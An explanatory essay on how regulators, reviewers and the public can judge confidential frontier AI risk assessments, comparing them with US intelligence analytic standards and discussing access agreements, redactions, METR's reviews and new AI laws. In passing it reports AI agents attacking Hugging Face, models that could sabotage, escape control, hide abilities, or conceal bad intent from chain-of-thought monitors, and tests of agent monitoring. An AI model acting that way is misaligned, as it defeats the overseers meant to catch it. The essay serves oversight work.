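# How outsiders can judge the quality of confidential frontier AI risk assessments

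## Confidential risk assessments and intelligence standards

A frontier AI risk assessment is a developer's written judgment of how likely its most capable models are to contribute to severe harm, with the supporting evidence and argument. For example, a model might help someone build a biological weapon, sabotage the company that relies on it, or speed up AI research so much that safety work falls behind. Because developers assess their own models and keep much of the evidence secret, regulators, auditors and the public have to decide how far to trust a document they cannot read in full.

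Intelligence agencies have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A president or a general acts on an analyst's judgment without meeting the informant or seeing the intercepted message behind it. After some serious failures, the US agencies wrote standards for what makes such a judgment trustworthy, and many of them apply to AI developers.

### What the assessments contain and why parts are secret

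Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its rules for risk assessments in a voluntary framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under this policy, the company issues a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, staff set out the threat models, the specific ways a model might cause a catastrophe. They give test results and other evidence about what each model can do and how it tends to behave, describe the company's safeguards, and judge how much risk remains with those safeguards working. They also explain whether they think the benefits justify that risk, and review what has changed since the previous report.

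Only part of a risk assessment is measurement. A test may show that a model completes 70% of a set of programming tasks, but somebody has to judge from mixed evidence whether the same model could double the pace of a laboratory's research. In February, Anthropic (2026) conceded in its log of policy updates that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

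Most of the reasons for secrecy are easy to understand. A full account of a biology test, including the questions the model answered well, could help someone plan an attack. A description of how a company guards its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) could help a thief. Competitors would pay a great deal for details of training methods. Anthropic's policy allows redaction (removing text before a document goes to a less trusted reader) for reasons including public safety, intellectual property, legal duties and personal privacy. It also commits the company to disclosing that each redaction exists.

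These reasons can overlap. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other developers. Such evidence is a trade secret, and for anyone worried about the pace of AI it is also a safety secret. A redaction can also hide a weak argument, and readers can't tell from the redaction which of these reasons applies.

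### Lab L and its three kinds of reader

Suppose a company, Lab L, judges in a confidential report that its model M is "very unlikely" to double the pace of the lab's research within six months. The report cites a benchmark series (related tests the lab has run on successive models), a survey of 20 staff, and internal logs of how employees use M.

The forecast matters because a lab that doubles its pace could reach more dangerous capabilities before it has safeguards ready for them. Anthropic's actual policy sets a threshold at roughly this point: a doubling in the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, where automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. According to a footnote in the policy, doubling researchers' productivity is different, since twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress. Lab L's phrase "the pace of the lab's research" could mean either,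 and a careful reader would want to know which before considering the evidence.

What a reader can do about such a question depends on access.

A full-access reviewer is an outsider whom the developer allows to read the unredacted assessment and ask for the evidence behind it. At Lab L, this person could request the wording of the survey and the 20 sets of answers. Such reviewers already exist. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from AI agents inside their companies. Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviewers who see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, and who publish their comments. The company calls this an experiment because no well-established organizations or procedures exist for such reviews.

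A summary reader, such as a regulator, receives a structured confidential summary but not the underlying evidence. Lab L's summary might be a few pages covering the judgment, the kinds of evidence and the main doubts. The summary reader can spot a missing assumption and ask questions, but cannot recompute a benchmark score or check whether the survey left anyone out.

Public readers see only the redacted version, which may contain very little on a given point. For example, the table of contents of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, lists one appendix only by its number and the words "Appendix redacted".

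Under Anthropic's policy, a report counts as "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. This test is useful, but the decision belongs to the company's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy), its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with its own oversight role. A significantly redacted report must get an outside review only if it covers models past the research-automation threshold, although the trust can ask for a review at other times.

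### From Iraq to written standards

Most customers of intelligence are in roughly the same position as someone reading a summary of a confidential risk assessment. An agency that names an informant may lose the informant, and publishing an intercepted message shows the other side which channel to stop using. So these customers, like Lab L's readers, need a report that shows how strong the evidence is even where the evidence itself has to stay hidden.

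The US agencies failed badly at this in October 2002. In a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgment for policymakers, they concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program, possessed biological weapons and probably held up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no evidence of a renewed nuclear program, no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones. A presidential commission reviewed the agencies' files and, in its *Case Study: Iraq* (2005), blamed analysts for letting suspicion harden into a presumption and for failing to tell policymakers how little evidence they had. It did not fault the suspicion itself, given Iraq's history of using and hiding such weapons. The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the judgments, which poor collection and poor analysis were enough to explain.

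Congress had already acted when the commission reported. The attacks of September 11, 2001 had created pressure to reorganize the agencies, and the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee (2004) wanted to turn their Cold War structure into an integrated one that could counter terrorism. The *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies and included sections on alternative analysis, analytic integrity and the protection of objectivity. The integrity section, now in the U.S. Code as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* (2021), required the director to assign someone to ensure that finished analysis was timely, objective, free of political considerations, based on all available sources and properly made. That person is not allowed to help produce the analysis.

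The law did not define "properly made." The director's office did so in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which the then director, Mike McConnell, issued on June 21, 2007, as FAS's *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX* recorded at the time. James Clapper signed a revised version in January 2015. People usually mean this version, with its later technical amendments, when they refer to the analytic standards.

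Thomas Fingar led the reforms as the first deputy director of national intelligence for analysis. In *From Mandate to Results* (2024), he describes most of the requirements as a repackaging of methods that analysts across the agencies already used, consciously or not. But new analysts from different agencies now trained together, and an office outside their own agency graded samples of their work against a common list. Fingar thinks the quality of analysis improved as a result. His view is informed but not independent, since he ran the program.

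### The standards in plain words

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive itself (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence), has five standards. Analysis must be objective, which means that analysts know their own assumptions and take contrary information seriously. It must be independent of political consideration, so nobody shapes a judgment to suit an audience or a policy. It must be timely enough for the customer to act on. It must draw on all available sources, and analysts should point out important gaps. Last, it must follow nine standards of tradecraft, the agencies' word for professional method:

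1. Describe the sources, data and methods, including what makes them more or less credible.
2. State how uncertain the main judgments are and why, using a fixed vocabulary for probability.
3. Keep evidence apart from assumptions and judgments, and explain what follows if a key assumption is wrong.
4. Weigh other plausible explanations and outcomes, above all where uncertainty is high or where an improbable event would do great damage.
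5. Address what the customer needs to know and what the findings imply.
6. Put the main message first, argue for it clearly, and acknowledge significant evidence against it.
7. Explain how the judgment differs from earlier ones, or why it has stayed the same, and bring serious disagreements to the customer's attention.
8. Make the most accurate judgment the information allows, clearly enough for someone to check it later, and do not avoid a hard call for fear of being wrong.
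9. Use charts, maps and other visual material where they make the point better than text.

Most of these standards apply easily to Lab L. The staff survey is a source, so the writers should report its weaknesses alongside its results. The belief that higher benchmark scores lead to faster research is an assumption, so they should label it as one and work out how the "very unlikely" judgment would change if it were wrong. If Lab L's previous report called the same event "remote", they should explain what changed. The ninth standard matters less, though a chart with no scale on its axis can mislead readers.

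The standards have critics within the profession. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief warns that they could become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise", and argues that they were designed for a world of scarce, secret information and long written reports, while today's agencies face huge volumes of commercial data. The first criticism applies to AI companies too, since a report can have a heading for every standard and very little under each one. The second applies less, because an outsider reading Lab L's report is short of information, as the standards assume.

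### Three separate questions

People who ask whether a risk assessment is "good" may be asking whether the report is well made, whether its evidence is real and complete, or whether its forecasts came true. Assessments often do well on one of these and badly on another. The distinction is easy to miss with the Iraq estimate, which did badly on all three.

Suppose Lab L's analysts reason carefully from usage logs that omit the team that relies on M most. Their report could meet every standard in ICD 203 and still rest on incomplete evidence. The evidence can also be false, as when US analysts relied on an informant code-named Curveball, who had made up his account of Iraq's mobile weapons laboratories. Good method makes such errors easier to catch because it requires analysts to describe their evidence, but someone still has to check the evidence directly to find out whether the description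 is true.

A badly argued report can also have a correct conclusion. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. That finding left open whether the conclusion was true.

Outcomes are equally hard to interpret. If six months pass and Lab L's pace has not doubled, the analysts may have understood M well, or a shortage of computer chips may have slowed everyone down. If the pace does double, that alone does not show that the analysts were careless, because "very unlikely" means the event could still happen. It takes a long run of forecasts, rather than one, to separate skill from luck.

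The questions also require different levels of access. A reader can judge much of the reasoning from a decent summary, but only a reviewer with full access can check the logs. Anyone can compare a forecast with what happened, provided that the lab stated the forecast precisely and later publishes the result.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The analytic standards were written for readers with security clearances. A cleared official who doubts a judgment can ask the analysts about it and may be allowed to see more. Even these safeguards have failed. The *Case Study* recounts that serious doubts about Curveball did not reach Secretary of State Colin Powell before his speech on Iraq to the United Nations, though he was trying to remove questionable material from it. Lab L's public readers cannot question anyone, and a description of evidence that would satisfy a cleared official may be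 useless to them if the description itself is redacted.

Enforcement also happens inside government. According to ODNI, its staff evaluate hundreds of finished products from all the agencies and interview senior customers, and an ombuds confidentially hears complaints from analysts who think a judgment has lost its objectivity. Congress gets an annual report, but in Fingar's time a single report covered all the agencies. Fingar's office gave each agency's own results only to that agency, to avoid invidious comparisons, so even the overseers in Congress saw only a summary.

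Enforcement by insiders does not settle arguments about bias either. In February, the CIA (2026) announced that its director had ordered 19 products retracted or substantially revised for failing standards of tradecraft and political independence. Several former officials appealed to the same standards after reading the three products that the agency released in redacted form, and saw no fundamental flaws in tradecraft. *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, written by a former colleague and published in The Contrarian, takes the same view.

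An AI developer under a voluntary policy is subject to less oversight than this. Anthropic commits to an annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, and to a channel for staff to report violations anonymously. However, the review does not assess the substance of the risk judgments.

The most important difference is probably that a developer assesses its own product. Intelligence analysts have careers and pet theories, but they usually have no financial stake in the country they are writing about, whereas a favorable finding lets Lab L release M on schedule. Intelligence agencies also separate analysis from decision-making, at least on paper, and make no policy recommendations. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide both whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the model. This doesn't mean that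 such an assessment is wrong, but a reviewer should look hardest at doubtful choices that favored release.

A developer can gather evidence more easily than an intelligence agency can. Before the war, the United States had no embassy in Iraq and few people in a position to know about Iraq's weapons. Lab L owns M and can rerun the benchmark or survey 200 people instead of 20, so it has much less excuse for thin evidence. This advantage may not hold if the model is deceptive. ICD 203 tells analysts to consider whether an adversary is deceiving them, and the model being tested could eventually be that adversary. Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of proof for a future stage when models do much of the research behind a risk assessment and are capable of manipulating the evidence.

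Finally, catastrophes are so rare that it takes a long time to learn from experience whether a lab has estimated their probability correctly. Suppose Lab L put the chance of a catastrophe from its models at 1% a year, when the true figure was 5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would still be about 60% (0.95^10), compared with about 90% if the lab had been right. Ten years without one would therefore favor the lab's figure over the true one by odds of only about three to two. Single dramatic outcomes can also mislead. After the 1991 Gulf War, US analysts discovered that they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program. They concluded that Iraq was good at hiding things, and a decade later some of them interpreted the absence of evidence as a sign of successful concealment. Lab L's forecast about M is more useful to learn from than a forecast of catastrophe, because the outcome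 will be known in six months and the lab can then make another forecast.

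## Choosing the reviewer and agreeing access

Before outsiders can judge Lab L's forecast, someone needs access to the report. A law may require the lab to give documents to a regulator, but laws mostly give readers only a summary. Reviewers with full access usually get it by agreement with the lab, so the lab helps write the terms. A legislature may also ask for the documents, but it may get nothing unless it can compel an answer.

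### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts its heaviest duties on companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. With each new frontier model, such a company must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office receives these summaries in confidence, but not the assessments themselves.

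The company may redact what it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. It must describe the character of the redactions and the reasons for them, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

California law might not require Lab L to report its forecast about M. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from listed causes such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Faster research is not a listed cause. The forecast belongs in the summary if Lab L treats faster research as a step toward one of those harms, but the lab could argue that the forecast is only about productivity.

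New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Later amendments brought it close to California's law, including on redaction and retention, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's usual 15 days. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to send the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The public gets a summary at most. Signatories must also keep their technical documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused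 to sign it, but the AI Act on which it is based binds everyone who sells such models in the EU. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, appoint experts to evaluate a model, and fine companies.

The European report is of limited use here because it isn't due until a model goes on the market. If Lab L kept M for its own researchers, as it might with a model that speeds up research, it could run M for months before the AI Office saw anything. California's duty covers internal use but produces only a summary. The code also expects companies to give external evaluators appropriate access, but it doesn't settle what "appropriate" means in practice.

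### The White House accord

The main US federal measure on outside reviewers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a list of voluntary commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed on September 29, 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

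The accord had no dates at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the administration and the companies have since agreed. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

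These deadlines concern hiring, and a company could meet the first one with a contract that lets the auditor read very little. Another question is who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" This is a good question, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from an accreditation rule. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they examine, but they work under licensing rules and can lose their license or be sued for bad work. AI evaluators face few comparable rules or penalties.

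A government tester avoids the problem of fees but, even with no ties to Lab L, could be under political pressure to find that American labs are doing fine. The Commerce Department tests AI at its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. The analytic standards treat independence from politics as a separate requirement.

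### Competence, money and shares

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models, including knowledge of how the tests can go wrong, and should not hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. The company names METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and says it is in early talks with others, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

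These organizations can't replace one another. A biosecurity group would be the wrong choice for Lab L, however independent it was. The reviewer needs people who, between them, understand how software teams measure output, can spot a badly worded survey, and know from running benchmarks how scores can mislead. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a related point from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

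Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. According to METR (2025), the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. SecureBio follows its own practices, which expand on AEF-1. Such standards are a useful start because outsiders can ask whether a particular review followed them.

METR reports that it is funded by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does use large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. METR (2026) disclosed that a thief who stole one of its access keys in March 2026 ran up about $600,000 of usage over three weeks, all on credits that a developer had given METR. Free credits differ from a fee because they pay for tests rather than salaries, but an evaluator that needs them still depends on the company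 to some degree. Donations have made it easier for METR to refuse fees, and its *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in six months.

Few other reviewers could raise that much, and a rule against all payment would exclude most commercial firms. If Lab L pays its reviewer, it should at least fix the fee in advance, pay it whatever the verdict, and disclose the amount with the verdict. A reviewer who hopes for next year's contract may still go easy on the lab. Payment through a regulator or an industry-wide fund would weaken that incentive.

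Individual shareholdings are simpler to deal with. Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies deceptive behavior in AI, removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. An agreement should probably extend this rule to job offers, since many people able to do this work could also work for a lab, and a reviewer negotiating for a job at Lab L has a reason to please the lab.

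### What the reviewer may see and ask

An access agreement should begin with its scope, because a company can share many documents that do not matter. In August 2026 Anthropic issued a Risk Report, and METR staff reviewed two parts of it with very different access. For the part on misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". For the part on automated research, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version and extensive other non-public data. A member of the public who saw only that METR had reviewed the report would not know that the access differed.

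At Lab L, a reviewer with the first kind of access could judge whether the argument about M is coherent, but would need the second kind to find out what the usage logs contain.

No list drawn up in advance will include everything, so the reviewer needs a right to ask for more. METR's review of an Anthropic report in October 2025 is a workable example. METR said that Anthropic supplied existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Existing documents are especially useful because their writers did not have a reviewer in mind. A good agreement sets a deadline for the lab to answer each request and lets the reviewer publish how many requests the lab refused.

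Interviews work best if the reviewer picks the interviewees and no manager sits in. One of the 20 staff in Lab L's survey might believe that M has already doubled the pace of work but not want to say so in front of the executive who signed the report. California's law protects employees who work on catastrophic risk when they report certain dangers to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to the right people inside the company, but its list does not include outside reviewers. Lab L should therefore promise in the agreement not to punish anyone for what they tell the reviewer, and the reviewer should not have to name sources.

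Anthropic has gone furthest in public toward open-ended access. Since October 2026 it has given six METR employees what it calls "employee-like access". They have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. It compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Both groups have daily contact with staff and ask questions informally, but METR's team is there by contract, without the legal powers of a bank regulator.

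OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. It sorts its outside testing into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR spent six days on site in August 2026, without payment, investigating an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, later spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents.

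On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase of embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of what chief executive Sam Altman promised in September, which was embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible, which would mean the accord requires less than Altman promised.

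Google and Meta joined METR's pilot in early 2026 and gave METR access to internal models. They have also promised to hire auditors under the accord. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Frontier Model Forum (2025) says members may use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm or supplement their own. This lets the company decide when a review is appropriate, and it might not want one in the case that most needs an outsider.

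The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models by agreement, so a developer can refuse. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Some people in Britain feared that reviews of frontier AI would be left to Washington alone.

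### Who controls the text

A reviewer who has seen everything may still be unable to report it. The agreement has to state whether the company can block publication, what it may cut, and whether the reviewer may tell readers about the cuts. METR's 2026 engagements differed on all three points.

| | Pilot, early 2026 | Misalignment review, October 2026 | Embedded team at Anthropic, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
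| Can the company block publication? | No | Yes | No |
| What may it redact? | Any non-public information about itself | Any part of the review | Information in narrow categories fixed beforehand |
| What may METR tell readers about the cuts? | It noted them if it judged them highly relevant | It stated that there were none | That they exist, and whether they were justified |

Anthropic did not use its veto in October. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed during its review of the text. But an unused veto can still affect a report, because a writer who knows that the company can stop publication may soften a sentence before anyone objects, and readers can't measure that effect. The simplest remedy is to refuse the veto and give the company a short period to point out factual errors.

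Some power to redact is unavoidable. The categories Anthropic announced for the embedded team include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, which few reviewers would want to publish. Such categories help only if they stay narrow. Three weeks after the announcement, METR wrote that in its acceleration study Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information". The two descriptions seem inconsistent unless the study ran on separate terms. A reader should look for the terms of the particular review rather than rely on a general announcement.

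METR's principles of October 14, 2026 offer some protection even where a company's redaction rights are broad, because they allow METR to disclose that the company made redactions and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. For Lab L, METR could write, "our doubts about the forecast rest mainly on usage data that the lab removed." A regulator would then know which data to ask for, without competitors learning anything about M.

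*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives another reason to keep redactions small. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. If evaluators release only a high-level verdict, nobody outside can tell whether they investigated well. Publishing their evidence and methods lets outside scientists judge the evaluators too, so a company gains less by hiring friendly ones. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time make complete openness impossible. The choice of reviewer matters more when a lab insists on heavy redaction, because readers have to take more on trust.

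### Good relations and the silent exit

The early 2026 pilot with four companies is instructive because METR was frank about the pilot's weaknesses. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report covering all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication for notice, not approval. METR considered this an improvement on earlier agreements, some of which had required a company's approval before publication.

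METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR also decided which redactions were important enough to mention, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR attributes part of this to its need for strong working relationships with the companies. It stands by its conclusions, but that need shaped the design, including the silent exit, and some smaller decisions. In the smaller decisions, METR set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

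METR had decent reasons to make these concessions. No template existed, participation was voluntary, and a stricter offer might have attracted fewer companies or none. METR also gained experience and a precedent. However, METR could not do the study without the companies, and they had little to lose by walking away, so they inevitably had more bargaining power.

Letting a company withdraw silently is probably the most damaging concession, because it distorts what the public sees. Suppose Lab L joins a similar exercise, and the reviewer discovers that the usage logs omit the team that relies on M most. Lab L then withdraws. The published report covers the companies that stayed, and readers cannot learn that a fifth one started. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the published reviews will make the industry look better than it is. A company may also leave for an innocent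 reason, such as a shortage of staff time.

An agreement can let either side end a review early, as long as the public is told. Lab L and the reviewer could announce the review at the start, with its scope and expected end date. If it ended early, the reviewer could disclose that and say who ended it, without giving confidential reasons. The accord's deadline could have a similar effect if companies publicly named their auditors, since people would notice if one was no longer involved.

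### Keeping the secrets safe

Lab L has a fair reason to be careful about whom it lets in. A reviewer with access to several labs is an attractive target, and its defenses may be weaker than any of theirs. METR had two near misses in 2026. The theft of the access key in March began with a flaw that switched off the login check in a researcher's hastily built web application. In May, attackers used AI agents to probe METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff, possibly to gain access to frontier models. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database containing some sensitive output from non-public models. An independent researcher found the flaw in the database and reported it. METR believes that nobody took any sensitive data in either case.

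METR has published its precautions as well as its mistakes. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. For a non-public model, it limits the details to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". It also warns staff against confirming that they lack access to a model, because a few such denials would reveal which models they can access.

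Some of these rules have drawbacks. METR tells its staff not to use non-public information to comment on labs outside official communications. That is sensible, but a reviewer who hears Lab L's chief executive misdescribe the forecast on television may have to keep quiet. The agreement should address this, for example by letting the reviewer issue a correction when the company misstates the review's findings.

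Security should also match what the reviewer handles. RUSI (2026), a report from a British defense think tank, presents a matrix relating types of access to their risks, which came out of workshops with AI developers, evaluators and security specialists. Reading 20 survey answers in a room at Lab L is far less dangerous than taking away a copy of M's weights, so the lab should not be able to refuse the first request by citing the danger of the second. A locked room and a lab computer would be enough for most of what a reviewer needs to check the forecast about M.

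### A parliamentary committee asks

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full, unredacted version of METR's acceleration study and the basis for the redactions.

On December 4, Anthropic refused to share the missing material with the committee. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

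Byrne (2026) answered the same day with a narrower request for a confidential copy by Friday, December 11. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee with a duty of scrutiny. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

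Byrne's argument is logically stronger. White's reason explains why competitors should not read the material, but a committee of MPs is not a competitor. The reason applies to the committee only if the material might leak or the MPs might publish it. That is plausible, because in December 2018 another Commons committee published internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, after obtaining them from a businessman who was visiting London. White's letter does not mention that case or any fear of a leak.

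Commons committees have a formal power to send for papers, which the committee could use to demand the report. In practice, the House can do little to punish a refusal beyond declaring it a contempt, and Anthropic is based in San Francisco. As a compromise, a few members, or a technical adviser acceptable to both sides, could read the report in a supervised room without taking a copy. They would still see only METR's account of the evidence.

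### How overseers see classified analysis

Legislators who oversee intelligence agencies have stronger rights to information. In the United States, the National Security Act requires the agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" and to provide material that the committees request, though agencies may take account of the need to protect especially sensitive sources and methods. In return, the committees accept that their staff must hold security clearances and read classified papers in secure rooms.

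Britain has a dedicated body for this, the Intelligence and Security Committee, under the Justice and Security Act 2013. The prime minister nominates its members and Parliament appoints them. Ministers can withhold some sensitive information from the committee, and the prime minister can require it to leave damaging material out of a published report. But the committee must then state in the report that it has left something out. METR's right to disclose redactions is a private version of the same rule. Byrne's committee deals with business and trade and lacks the intelligence committee's special powers and secure arrangements, so a company may be less willing to trust it.

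Inspectors general work inside the executive branch and have the most direct access. US law gives the inspector general for the intelligence agencies access to any employee and any record needed for the job, and the power to issue subpoenas. The Director of National Intelligence can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days. A lab could adopt a similar rule without any new law, keeping the right to refuse a reviewer's request provided it explains each refusal to its board and a regulator within a week.

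Legal rights have not always protected these overseers from the agencies they examined. From 2009, Senate staff investigating the CIA's detention program read millions of pages in a CIA-leased building, on a computer network the CIA had set up. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the part of the network reserved for the Senate staff. METR's team at Anthropic works on laptops issued by Anthropic. That is a reasonable way to stop secrets from leaving the building, but it could also let a company see which files its reviewers open and what they write in their drafts. Lab L's agreement should therefore say who may look at the logs of the reviewer's activity, and the reviewer should keep working notes on a machine the lab does not control.

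## Checking that nothing was withheld or changed

Even with good access, a reviewer starts from a document that the lab wrote. Suppose Lab L ran twelve benchmark series and its report cites only the most reassuring one. If M is close to doubling the lab's pace, and each series independently has a 20% chance of looking reassuring anyway, there is about a 93% chance (1 − 0.8^12) that at least one will. The writers can describe that series accurately, admit its weaknesses and reason carefully from it. A reviewer who studies the text will find nothing wrong, because the report omits the other eleven series.

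In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in medicine. They took 74 antidepressant trials that drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration and looked for them in the journals. Journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the agency judged positive. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read every published paper would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the true figure was about half. Turner's team could find the gap only because the agency had its own list of trials.

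Someone grading a text against ODNI's analytic standards can see whether it mentions contrary evidence, but not whether it mentions all of it.

### What METR had to take on trust

In October 2025, METR announced that it had reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that it agreed the risk was low. METR had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations. But it said it still had to assume that Anthropic made many of its claims in good faith, and that METR's practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game them.

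METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into newer models than older ones. METR could not directly verify these estimates. The estimates and some details of the differences between models were the only redactions that METR considered material to its assessment.

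METR's main defense against omissions was an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that Anthropic had to confirm or decline to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities. Another was that Anthropic had not withheld anything else that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous capabilities. A checklist like this is useful because it makes it harder for a company to leave something out of a report without lying and later say that nobody asked.

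The checklist also exposed a mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep its bad intentions out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the error to miscommunication inside the company. Follow-up questions can catch honest mistakes like this, but catching a dishonest lab requires evidence not selected by the lab.

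### The master copy and its versions

The reviewer should first confirm which version of the report is under review, because the text can change. In March, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions, dated February 11 and March 3, of Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The public version was still due for an update, which METR expected to resemble the March text "in content, though not necessarily in exact wording". The same thing happened with a different Anthropic report in May. Both times, METR published an original and an updated review, explained the differences in an appendix, and promised another update if the final public text affected its opinions.

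That was a sensible way to handle a draft that was still changing, but a small change of wording can matter a great deal in a risk assessment. If Lab L's reviewer approved a draft that called the doubling "unlikely" and the public version calls it "very unlikely", the reviewer appears to have endorsed a judgment that nobody outside the lab has checked.

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (directive ICD 206) requires US intelligence agencies to keep the fully sourced version of an analysis as the "document of record", together with every downgraded or sanitized copy. Agencies must also submit identical versions to a central library. A reader with security clearance can then compare the copies years later to check whether anything was withheld or changed.

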